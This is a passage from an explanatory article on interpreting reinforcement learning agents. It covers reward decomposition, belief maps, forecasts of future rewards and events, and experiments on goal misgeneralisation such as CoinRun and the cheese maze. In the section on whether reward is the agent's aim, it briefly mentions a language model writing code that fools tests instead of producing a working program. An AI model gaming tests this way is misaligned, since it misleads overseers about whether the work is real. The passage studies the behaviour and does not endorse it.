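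In one run, a simulated two-legged walker was influenced mostly by its reward for moving forward. The penalty for falling became the main influence twice, once when the walker was about to fall into a pit and once when it could no longer move forward and stood still rather than risk a fall. MacGlashan and colleagues also studied Lunar Lander with a different learning algorithm and found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. They, too, suspected that the agent relied on these rewards too much.

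### Do the parts help people?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the bar charts on 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game with six reward components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four targets the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

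Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group with no explanations. When Anderson and colleagues combined the two groups that had seen reward bars, they found that these participants did significantly better than everyone else. The corresponding effect for saliency maps was weaker and not significant by the usual standard.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a fault in the agent: it predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. The agent had learned with drSARSA, so its values still reflected the random attacks on friendly units that it had made while exploring. After training, it attacked friendly units only when it had no other option. This result favours the bars, although most people who saw them missed the fault.

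The predictions were less encouraging. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and the best group varied from one decision to the next. At one decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with no explanation did best. Some participants with both explanations complained that there was too much to consider, and this group ran out of time more often than the other three combined. The evidence for reward bars is therefore mixed when judged by simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the agent will do.

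Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked an easier question. They trained agents with different priorities and had participants judge which of two reward components an agent gave higher priority. After screening, 127 participants remained in a highway study and 159 in a Pac-Man study. Two of the four conditions included reward bars. The conditions also differed in whether the situations shown were chosen at random from the agent's experience or because the choice of action mattered most in them.

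Reward bars improved people's answers in both studies. Choosing important situations helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the reward bars gave no significant further improvement overall. It may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people given both were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people given only reward bars. People's confidence and satisfaction did not rise in line with their accuracy, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to test whether it works.

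The task favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a person asked which reward an agent values more can often read the answer off the chart. In the Pac-Man study, the researchers also used the agents' Q-values, along with their behaviour, to decide the right answers. The agents learned with HRA, so their component values may have been poor forecasts of the rewards the agents would receive. That probably mattered little for a question about priorities, but it would matter to someone who wanted to predict the agent's next move.

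### The designer's names

Even accurate component values depend on how the designer divided the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues note that the same reward can be split in infinitely many ways. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had combined damage and energy into one component called "running costs". Going right would then be worse by 1 on running costs and by 1 on delay, and the bonus of 3 would outweigh both. The minimal sufficient explanation for going right would now list the bonus as the only advantage and leave out damage, even though the robot, its policy and its total Q-values would be the same.

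A designer could also split damage into two equal components, one for the robot and one for its cargo, each with a difference of 2. The bonus would then be the largest single advantage, and it would take three advantages to outweigh the disadvantages. The "main reason" for a choice therefore depends partly on how the designer divides the reward. Useful components are ones that the person asking already understands and cares about, and they can't be derived from the mathematics.

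A component's name can also be too broad. A large crash component shows that the car expected to avoid a crash by swerving, but not whether it would have hit a crate, a van or a cyclist. Knowing the type of reward the agent seeks is therefore not always enough, although Saulières writes that it is when the reward is decomposed. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, propose showing the reward bars together with what would happen after the chosen action and after the alternative. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split each component further by time to show when the agent expects each reward. This would distinguish the drone's single treasure chest from its four coins, even though both are the same kind of reward. Another approach, embedded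 self-predictions, makes the agent calculate its Q-values from forecasts of quantities that people have named.

### Rewards without ready-made parts

In its standard form, the method needs the separate parts of the reward during training, which is inconvenient for someone who already has a trained agent. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns each part separately. The system then runs the trained agent forward in a simulator and adds up the rewards for each part.

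The researchers tried the method on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two connected tanks at the right levels. For one decision, the results showed that the agent first reduced the error in one tank and later reduced the error in both. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and tested only this one system, so it is unclear how well the method works on other systems or whether it helps operators. The method also needs readable reward code and a good simulator.

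A more basic difference is that a drQ agent chooses its action by adding up its component values, whereas the agent in *TalkToAgent* never used the numbers that the simulator produced. Those numbers show what the agent's action leads to, which may be exactly what an operator wants to know, but that result may have played no part in the agent's choice. Agents that learn directly from the returns they receive raise a similar problem. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values are less closely linked to these agents' decisions.

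This makes the method hard to apply to language models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a reward model typically scores a complete response, so training provides one number and no named parts. A reward model built from labelled features, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, could in principle supply some parts, and a critic could learn to forecast each one. But a language model does not use a critic when it writes, so the forecasts would describe the likely reward for its words and would not necessarily explain why it chose them.

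Recent research on language models has analyzed decisions in other ways. *The Value Axis* (2026) looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether the model is doing well. It uses 300 generated conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule from positive and negative feedback, and compares the activity before and after the model finds the rule. This gives a single measure of success, not broken down by type of reward. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents in a grid world described in text, and separates what an agent believes about its surroundings, which outcomes it prefers and how it turns the two into an action. An agent can fail because it misjudged where it was, and dividing up the reward would not reveal that.

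A reward with only one part can't be broken down to explain a choice. This is true of a language model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and of the agent at A, which earns a reward only at the goal. If the agent goes through B instead of C, the chart has a single bar showing the difference between the two Q-values, which is what needed explaining. A belief map, learned alongside the Q-values, can add the missing information by recording where the agent expects to go after each action.

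## Recording what the agent expects to happen

Suppose the agent at A has a Q-value of 10 for going through B and 7.5 for going through C. It prefers B, but these numbers don't show why C looks worse. The agent may have learned that it gets stuck on the way to C a quarter of the time, or it may have tried C only twice, so its estimate has not yet risen to 10. Yau and colleagues claim that post-hoc methods cannot in general recover what an agent expects to happen, and they offer a proof.

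### One value, two futures

The proof is a counterexample. Two branches lead away from a state s₀, and each ends in a reward of 2. Without discounting, s₀ is worth 2 whichever branch the agent takes. An agent that always goes left would have the same values as one that always goes right, so someone who has only the values can't tell which future the agent expects.

This example works because the branches have equal value. If the right branch ended in a reward of 1, an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value would go left, and anyone who had its Q-values and knew the environment could work that out. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yau and colleagues similarly pointed out that one counterexample shows only that recovery is not always possible, not that it is never possible.

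The proof also covers only what can be worked out from the values. Someone who has the policy as well can see which way the agent turns at s₀. With a simulator, they can run the agent forward a thousand times and count how often it ends up in each place. The same reviewer thought this would be easy, and asked what a record made during training would add.

Recording what the agent expects is more informative than a simulation if those expectations are wrong. The agent's Q-values depend on what happened in training, so they can differ from what a simulation shows will happen. An agent that crashed on a safe road in a few unlucky runs may avoid that road because its estimates still include the crashes. If an engineer makes it take the road in a simulator, nothing goes wrong, and the simulation doesn't explain the agent's choice. The conference's summary of the reviews criticised Yau and colleagues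 for relying on such a mismatch without saying so clearly, and suggested experiments to show that it occurs in practice.

Some trained agents also contain plans that their values don't reveal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and that has no built-in model of the game. They found plans in the network's internal activity and, by changing those plans, confirmed that they affect what the agent does.

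*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines a model of its environment. The agent takes a goal as an input, so researchers can offer it a choice between two incompatible goals and infer from its action which is easier to achieve. From enough of these choices, they can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. If the agent can handle sequences of up to 100 sub-goals and succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, the error for an outcome with a true probability of one half is at most about 0.075. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the estimates are less accurate.

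This doesn't help with the agent at A, which has one goal and cannot be given another. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy reveals nothing useful about these probabilities.

### The belief map

Yau and colleagues propose learning a belief map, H(s, a), alongside each Q-value. For every combination of state and action in the task, the map records the number of times the agent expects to reach that combination after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The idea is close to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) defines as the expected discounted number of visits to each state.

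After a step from s to s′, the agent updates its Q-value and its map together:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γQ(s′, a⁺)

H(s, a) moves towards 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺)

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the step the agent has just taken and 0 everywhere else. The second line is ordinary Q-learning, and the third has the same form but counts visits instead of adding up rewards.

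Multiplying each entry in the map by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, should give the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training, provided that all Q-values and maps start at zero. At the start, both sides are zero. If the equation holds before an update, it also holds for the two targets, because multiplying 1(s, a) by the rewards and summing gives r, and doing the same with γH(s′, a⁺) gives γQ(s′, a⁺). The Q-value and the map move the same fraction of the way to their targets, so the equation still holds after the update. The argument needs each state and action to have a fixed reward.

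Starting at zero matters because a higher starting Q-value, which engineers sometimes use to encourage exploration, includes points that don't come from any expected visit. If a Q-value starts at 5, the map will not add up to it until training has removed those 5 points.

If the discount factor is 1 and the agent goes left in the two-branch example, its map for s₀ has a 1 for the step it takes there, a 1 for the step on the left branch that earns 2, and a 0 for the right branch. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the value, 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2. If the agent goes right, the 1 and the 0 for the branches are swapped, so the map is different but the value is still 2.

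For the same reason, passing this check doesn't prove that a map is right. If these two agents swapped maps, both maps would still pass. The reason to trust a map is that it was trained on the same steps as the Q-values, with the same assumed next actions.

The map can also settle the question about C. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, meaning that each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and the reward is 10 for the step from C to the goal. These two maps for setting off towards C both give a Q-value of 7.5:

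| What happened in training | Setting off for C | Step from C to the goal | Getting stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got stuck a quarter of the time | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The agent tried this route twice and never got stuck | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first column counts the step that the agent is taking now, so the entry should be at least 1. It starts at zero, rises to 0.5 after one update and to 0.75 after two. An entry below 1 therefore means that the agent has had too little experience of the action. (The second row assumes that the agent already knows the step from C to the goal well, perhaps because it started some episodes at C.)

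A map does not require splitting the reward into named components first, and it could have separate entries for the crate and the van, which the swerving car's crash component combined. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a record of this kind gives a policy's Q-values under any reward function, with no further training. An engineer could therefore double the crash penalty and recalculate what the car's present policy would be worth, although a car trained with that penalty might drive differently.

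The drawback is that the maps take up a lot of storage. A task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values, and each needs a map with 3,000 entries, which makes 9 million numbers in all. Saulières describes a method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew that stores only the probability of reaching the goal from each state and the number of steps it takes. This is enough to tell, for example, how likely the agent is to reach the goal in eight steps, but not which route it will take.

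### An agent with the wrong odds

Yau and colleagues trained an agent to play blackjack, a card game in which the player draws cards to get close to 21 and goes bust by exceeding it. The agent learned from a small, fixed collection of stored experience, and its belief map showed that it expected to go bust more often than it actually would.

For example, a player who holds a ten and a six goes bust on eight of the 13 card ranks, or about 62 per cent of the time. If the collection contained ten draws from that hand and eight of them went bust, the agent would learn a figure of 80 per cent. Simulating the trained agent in a real game would give the correct figure of 62 per cent, but the agent would have based its decision on 80 per cent. An engineer could see from the map that the agent needs more data, not a different reward.

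The reviewer who had asked about simulation accepted that such cases can be engineered but wanted evidence that they matter in realistic settings. Another reviewer asked Yau and colleagues how anyone could tell that a map was wrong, and suggested building an agent whose intentions are known in advance or using a map to change an agent's behaviour. The blackjack agent partly meets the first suggestion, since a small sample is a known source of error, but it is only one case.

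The other experiments are harder to learn from. In cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, a deep Q-network's map was fuzzier than one stored as a table. The reviewer who raised the simulation question doubted that these maps showed much more than an agent behaving sensibly. In a task where a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, Yau and colleagues reported a bias in the deep agent, but the same reviewer could not see it in the figure.

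The proof of consistency does not cover deep networks. An update to a table changes one Q-value and one map, but a network uses the same weights for many states, so learning from one step also changes its forecasts for other states. The Q-values and the maps can change by different amounts, and they do not start at zero when the network's initial weights are random. The map multiplied by the rewards then only approximates the Q-value. One can measure the gap between the two, and a large gap is a reason to distrust the map.

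Discounting makes even an accurate map hard to read. Yau and colleagues give the taxi's discount factor as 1 in the paper and 0.9 in the supplement. With a factor of 1, a visit that is certain to happen ten steps from now has an entry of 1. With a factor of 0.9, the entry is 0.35, the same as for a 35 per cent chance of a visit right now. The agent has to forecast each time step separately to distinguish a distant event from an unlikely one.

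### When the rewards will arrive

Towers and colleagues do this for rewards, in a method they call temporal reward decomposition. An ordinary deep Q-network outputs one number for each action. Theirs outputs N + 1 numbers: the discounted reward expected at each of the next N steps, and the total expected after that. For the drone that chose between the treasure chest and the coins, the forecasts are:

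Upper path: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Lower path: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The agent adds up each list and picks the action with the higher total, so its forecasts determine what it does. A belief map, by contrast, is a record that the agent never uses.

Training resembles Q-learning, but each forecast has its own target. The first target is the reward the agent has just received. The others are the forecasts for the best action in the next state, discounted and moved one place later, because a reward three steps away from the next state is four steps away from this one. The last two numbers are added together to keep the list the same length. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, but the individual forecasts were wrong, as one would expect, since many lists have the same total.

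A long game would need a very long list. Grouping several steps into each number shortens the list but makes the timing less precise. With two steps per number, the list for the drone's lower path becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81, and the list for its upper path becomes 0, 0 and 3.26.

Towers and colleagues trained new networks to play Atari games by imitating published deep Q-network agents, first on a million stored steps and then on four million steps of the new network's own play. In sample runs, new agents forecasting 25 steps ahead scored 399 in Breakout (the original agent scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training was about 10 per cent slower than for an ordinary agent.

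The new agents' Q-values also ended up close to the teachers'. But the forecasts come from the new network, and as the two-branch example shows, agents with the same values can expect different futures. The forecasts are therefore only suggestive evidence of why the old agent made a past decision. This problem disappears if the new agent replaces the old one.

The forecasts were informative in the games that Towers and colleagues examined. Their agents count every reward as at most 1 point, so in these games an expected reward of 0.8 at a given step means an 80 per cent chance of scoring then. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected to score every eight or nine steps, which fits a game where it can shoot only periodically. Its forecast gave a high probability of scoring 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread the timing of the fourth score over steps 30 to 40. A Breakout agent expected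 to score about every 15 steps.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent forecast an earlier reward if it fired immediately and a later one if it did nothing. After that, the two forecasts were almost the same. The agent evidently expected to fire a moment later if it didn't fire now, so the choice mattered little. The difference between the two actions' Q-values could not have shown this, because a small risk of losing the submarine while waiting could have produced the same difference.

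Separate forecasts also make saliency maps more specific. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the ball most influenced the reward forecast for the next step. The bricks mattered more for the forecast 40 steps ahead. A saliency map for the Q-value would have combined these influences.

Reading a chart of 40 expected rewards takes some expertise. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) therefore uses a language model to summarise the forecasts in plain language. In a survey, 100 people tried to identify the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents from different kinds of explanation. Explanations about the future, which included these summaries and videos of similar past situations, worked significantly better than the two baselines, and people preferred them. The survey did not test whether people could identify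 the reason for a particular move.

### Outcomes step by step

Rewards alone don't always show what will happen, since two events may be worth the same number of points. The method from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* can forecast any event a person defines, such as refuelling or running out of fuel, by giving its probability at each future step.

It works by learning forecasts for longer and longer periods. The forecast for one step is the chance that the event happens immediately. The forecast for ten steps learns from what happened on the first step plus the nine-step forecast from the state that followed, assuming that the agent then acts according to its policy. Subtracting the nine-step forecast from the ten-step forecast leaves the probability of the event at the tenth step. If a taxi has a 50 per cent chance of dropping off its passenger within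 nine steps and a 70 per cent chance within ten, for example, the chance at the tenth step is 20 per cent. (This assumes no discounting.)

A person who asks why the agent didn't act differently needs forecasts for both the action it took and the alternative. Watching the agent and counting events gives no information about actions it never takes. If the forecasts are learned one step at a time, the data can include exploratory actions, while the forecasts still describe what would happen if the agent followed its policy afterwards.

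Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a taxi with up to 20 units of fuel. On each move, the taxi uses one unit and has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic and staying where it is. The taxi gets 10 points for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units in the same position, it was likely to refuel first and not begin the pick-up until around step 18. The forecast for 10 units still included some chance of refuelling, because the taxi heads for the gas station if it meets traffic early on.

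In another position, the policy moved south, and Ruggeri and colleagues asked why it had not moved east. Going south, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it had about a 50 per cent chance of running out of fuel. That is roughly the risk expected if it had just enough fuel for six moves, since the chance of at least one traffic delay is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. Going east meant refuelling first. The overall risk of running out was similar, so the extra driving and refuelling made east the worse option. An engineer who considers a 50 per cent risk unacceptable can see that something needs fixing, and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to adjust the failure penalty.

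They could calculate the exact probabilities for this small task, and the forecasts were typically off by less than 0.025. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the worst errors were large. For dropping off the passenger, the largest error was 0.12 for actions that the policy chose and 0.44 for actions that it rejected. For five of the six events, the worst errors came on rejected actions, which people ask about when they want a comparison.

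Most of the errors were underestimates. The forecasts start at zero, and a low forecast for one period lowers the forecasts for all longer periods. Starting at zero keeps a belief map consistent with its Q-values, but here it can make an event look unlikely just because the method has not had enough data.

### Explaining a finished agent

The methods differ most in what they require from someone who already has a trained agent:

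| Method | Forecast | What it needs | Works on a finished agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Visits to each state | The agent's training steps, as it learns | No |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Reward at each step | A larger output and a new training target | Only by training a new agent to imitate it |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Probability of chosen events at each step | The policy and more interaction with the environment | Yes |
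| Simulation | Anything the simulator records | The policy and a simulator | Yes |

Kim and colleagues write that they chose simulation for *TalkToAgent* because both temporal methods would require retraining the agent. This is true of temporal reward decomposition as Towers and colleagues used it, but Ruggeri and colleagues left the taxi's policy unchanged and trained only the forecasts. This training still took 5 million steps, ten times as many as training the policy.

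With a good simulator, it may be easier to run the policy many times from each action and count the results. Ruggeri and colleagues object to showing only the most likely future, which could hide the taxi's 50 per cent chance of running out of fuel, but many runs would reveal that risk. Their method is more useful when nobody can restart the environment from a chosen state. They also avoid using a learned model of the environment as the simulator, because its small errors add up over a long run.

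Neither approach recovers mistaken expectations. If Ruggeri and colleagues' method learned from new games of blackjack, it would recover the true chance of going bust rather than the mistaken one that shaped the agent's choice. Someone with the agent's original training data could do better. For an agent that uses tables, replaying every step in the original order would reproduce the Q-values and build the belief map along with them. Saving the training data is therefore the easiest precaution for an engineer who may have to explain an agent later.

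Even a perfect forecast applies only to the environment it was learned in. In Ruggeri and colleagues' experiment, the destination was in the same corner in every episode, so the taxi may have learned only to drive to that corner, just as the car in the earlier example may have learned only to head left. Someone would have to move the destination to find out, because the forecast would be equally accurate whether the taxi had learned to drive to the corner or to the destination.

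## Testing which goal the agent has learned

If the taxi still drives to the same corner after someone moves its destination, it was not turning south in order to drop off the passenger. Any explanation based on a reward function could be false in the same way.

### Is reward the agent's aim?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is usually not the goal a trained agent pursues. He says he believed the opposite when he wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory. His argument is about policy-gradient training, where a network can learn from reward without representing it, let alone pursuing it.

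Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising a wrapper and reaching for it. Later, the robot learns that the button produces reward. Turner doesn't expect it to try to press the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made to get reward. He adds that an intelligent robot would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

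Turner argues that training need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Training favours policies that collect a lot of reward, but it favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the environment, an agent that heads for red things does as well as one that heads for reward. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make this their main aim. In the terms that Miller takes from Dennett, Turner claims that reward explains "how come" an agent acts as it does, but usually not "what for".

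The dispute is partly about what "goal" means. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *two notions of a goal*, distinguishes success metrics from target states. Reward is a success metric during training, but explaining what the agent does afterwards requires knowing which states it is trying to reach.

Turner's argument is weaker for agents with broad training. Redness can stand in for reward in a single task, but not across tasks as different as solving mazes, writing sonnets and fixing code. Turner concedes that all these tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen habits specific to mazes. He adds that simply doing what each task requires would also earn the reward. He also says he did not analyse language models. His cleaning robot learned to pick up rubbish before it knew anything about reward, whereas a language model has read about reward, and about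 AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

Some agents are designed to pursue reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximises reward, is one of them, but doubts that we can learn much about real systems from it. A deep Q-network is an intermediate case. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward, but in a new situation that prediction may depend on something that merely accompanied reward in training.

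Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a given agent pursues reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. By this standard, a language model that writes code to fool the tests, instead of a working program, is not necessarily a reward optimizer. Passing the tests always earned reward in training, so the model may be pursuing either passed tests or reward. An experimenter would have to separate the two, for example by giving the model a way to raise its recorded score while the tests still fail.

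### Moving the coin

The same procedure works for any goals that earned the same reward in training. The experimenter lists the goals, builds situations in which they lead to different actions, and counts how often the agent follows each one. The agent has to remain competent in these situations, because if it fails before reaching any goal, its behavior doesn't show which one it was pursuing.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate the problem experimentally. In their version of the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent could earn full reward by heading for the coin, heading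 for the wall or just running right.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An engineer who had watched it jump over a pit in training might have said it was trying to reach the coin. The reward function supported this explanation, and nothing in the training levels could have shown it was wrong.

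An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The real agent collected the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

They ran similar tests in three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
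| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow line, placed at random | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the third task, the agent was mostly following the yellow line's colour, but nobody could have known this until the colour and the shape were separated. The line was in a different place in each maze, and the agent learned to find it wherever it was, so an engineer worried about location might have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the line. A passed test rules out the rival goals that it distinguishes, in the kinds of situation it covers, but it can't rule out a rival that nobody thought of.

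In the last task, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed one key. The agent treated keys as valuable in themselves, much as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge treated the top of the ladder, but this time the problem was not in the reward.

More varied training can prevent such failures. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In the cheese maze, by contrast, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. Another remedy is to let the agent continue learning on levels with moved coins, without giving it any reward there. *CoinRun*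 (2023) reports that an agent trained this way ended up pursuing the coin.

### When the critic and the policy disagree

An agent that ignores the coin may have learned to run right or to run to the wall at the end. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so it had learned to run right.

The critic had learned a different goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the wall was permeable, the estimate typically peaked when the agent was just to the left of it and fell once the agent had passed through.

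Someone explaining this agent could therefore conclude from the reward function that it is trying to reach the coin, from the critic that it is trying to reach the wall, or from the policy that it runs right regardless of either. A value estimate is better evidence when the agent uses it to choose actions, as a deep Q-network does. But a deep Q-network that had learned the critic's estimates would probably have stopped at the wall, and the reward function would still have given the wrong explanation.

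### A wrong goal or no goal

In a complicated environment, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal or has just stopped working. Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition that compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. In the first, the agent is trying to maximise some reward function R. In the second, it is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the possibilities:

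p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

η measures how plausible each reward function or rule was before anyone saw the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities in a small grid, where each square was a possible goal. One policy went reliably to the square where the goal had been in training. Its path was about 8 million times more probable under the first explanation than under the second. Another policy had memorised a sequence of moves and got stuck when it started from a different square. Starting from equal odds, the method gave only a 7 per cent probability that this policy was pursuing a goal. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, which makes it a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They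 acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where there are too many possible goals to sum over.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

A few varied levels may not always be enough, though the 2 per cent figure from CoinRun might suggest they are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can be perfect at a rival goal there and still do badly at the true one.

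Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point in any level, and 1 per cent of its training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the rival goal loses at most 1 point in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at the policy that pursues the rival goal. That policy could then fail badly after deployment if most levels there are distinguishing. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goals are easy for the network to learn.

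Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead of average return. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return that it misses out on:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. A policy that ignores the true goal can no longer hide behind its good average, because the adversary will keep choosing the levels where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible for any mixture of levels. (This assumes that the agent can observe everything about the level. The guarantee is weaker if it can't.)

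The test environment, "cheese in the corner", is a maze in which a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse could instead learn the rival goal of going to the corner. The share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Each mouse was then tested on 256 levels with the cheese away from the corner.

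Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10 per cent or more of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all produced mice that went to the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels did, and some succeeded with even fewer. These methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. ACCEL, the most flexible of them, also creates new levels by making small changes to the stored ones.

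In one of the other two environments, the cheese usually sat on a dish and the rival goal was to reach the dish. There, a 1 per cent share was enough even for ordinary training. In the other, a version of keys and chests, ordinary training again needed about 10 per cent, and ACCEL did worse than that when it had to estimate regret from experience. ACCEL treated the best return the agent had achieved in a level as the best possible. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so ACCEL underestimated its regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied the true maximum return, ACCEL worked in all three environments at every share above zero.

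In the corner environment at 1 per cent, one mouse can pursue the cheese and another the corner, even though both have the same reward function and train on the same mixture of levels. Knowing only the reward function and the mixture is therefore not enough to explain why either mouse turned left.

The adversary could also help test a finished agent. Unlike the usual procedure, a search for high regret does not need a list of rival goals, only the true reward and a way to generate levels. If the search finds levels where a taxi with plenty of fuel earns nothing, an engineer can watch what the taxi does there and form a hypothesis about its goal. High regret can also come from incompetence, so the engineer must still check that the taxi was driving sensibly. The search requires a reward function that is correct even in unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but note that it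 may not hold in practice.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

Even a long series of tests covers only the situations that someone has tried. If researchers could find where the network represents its goal, they could edit that representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. They first ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that block and the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner.

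The agent reached the cheese in 71 per cent of these mazes. Mini and colleagues could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the paths divide. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. They conclude that the agent has more than one goal, and that the situation determines which it pursues. The explanation "It turned left to get the cheese" may therefore be true in only some mazes.

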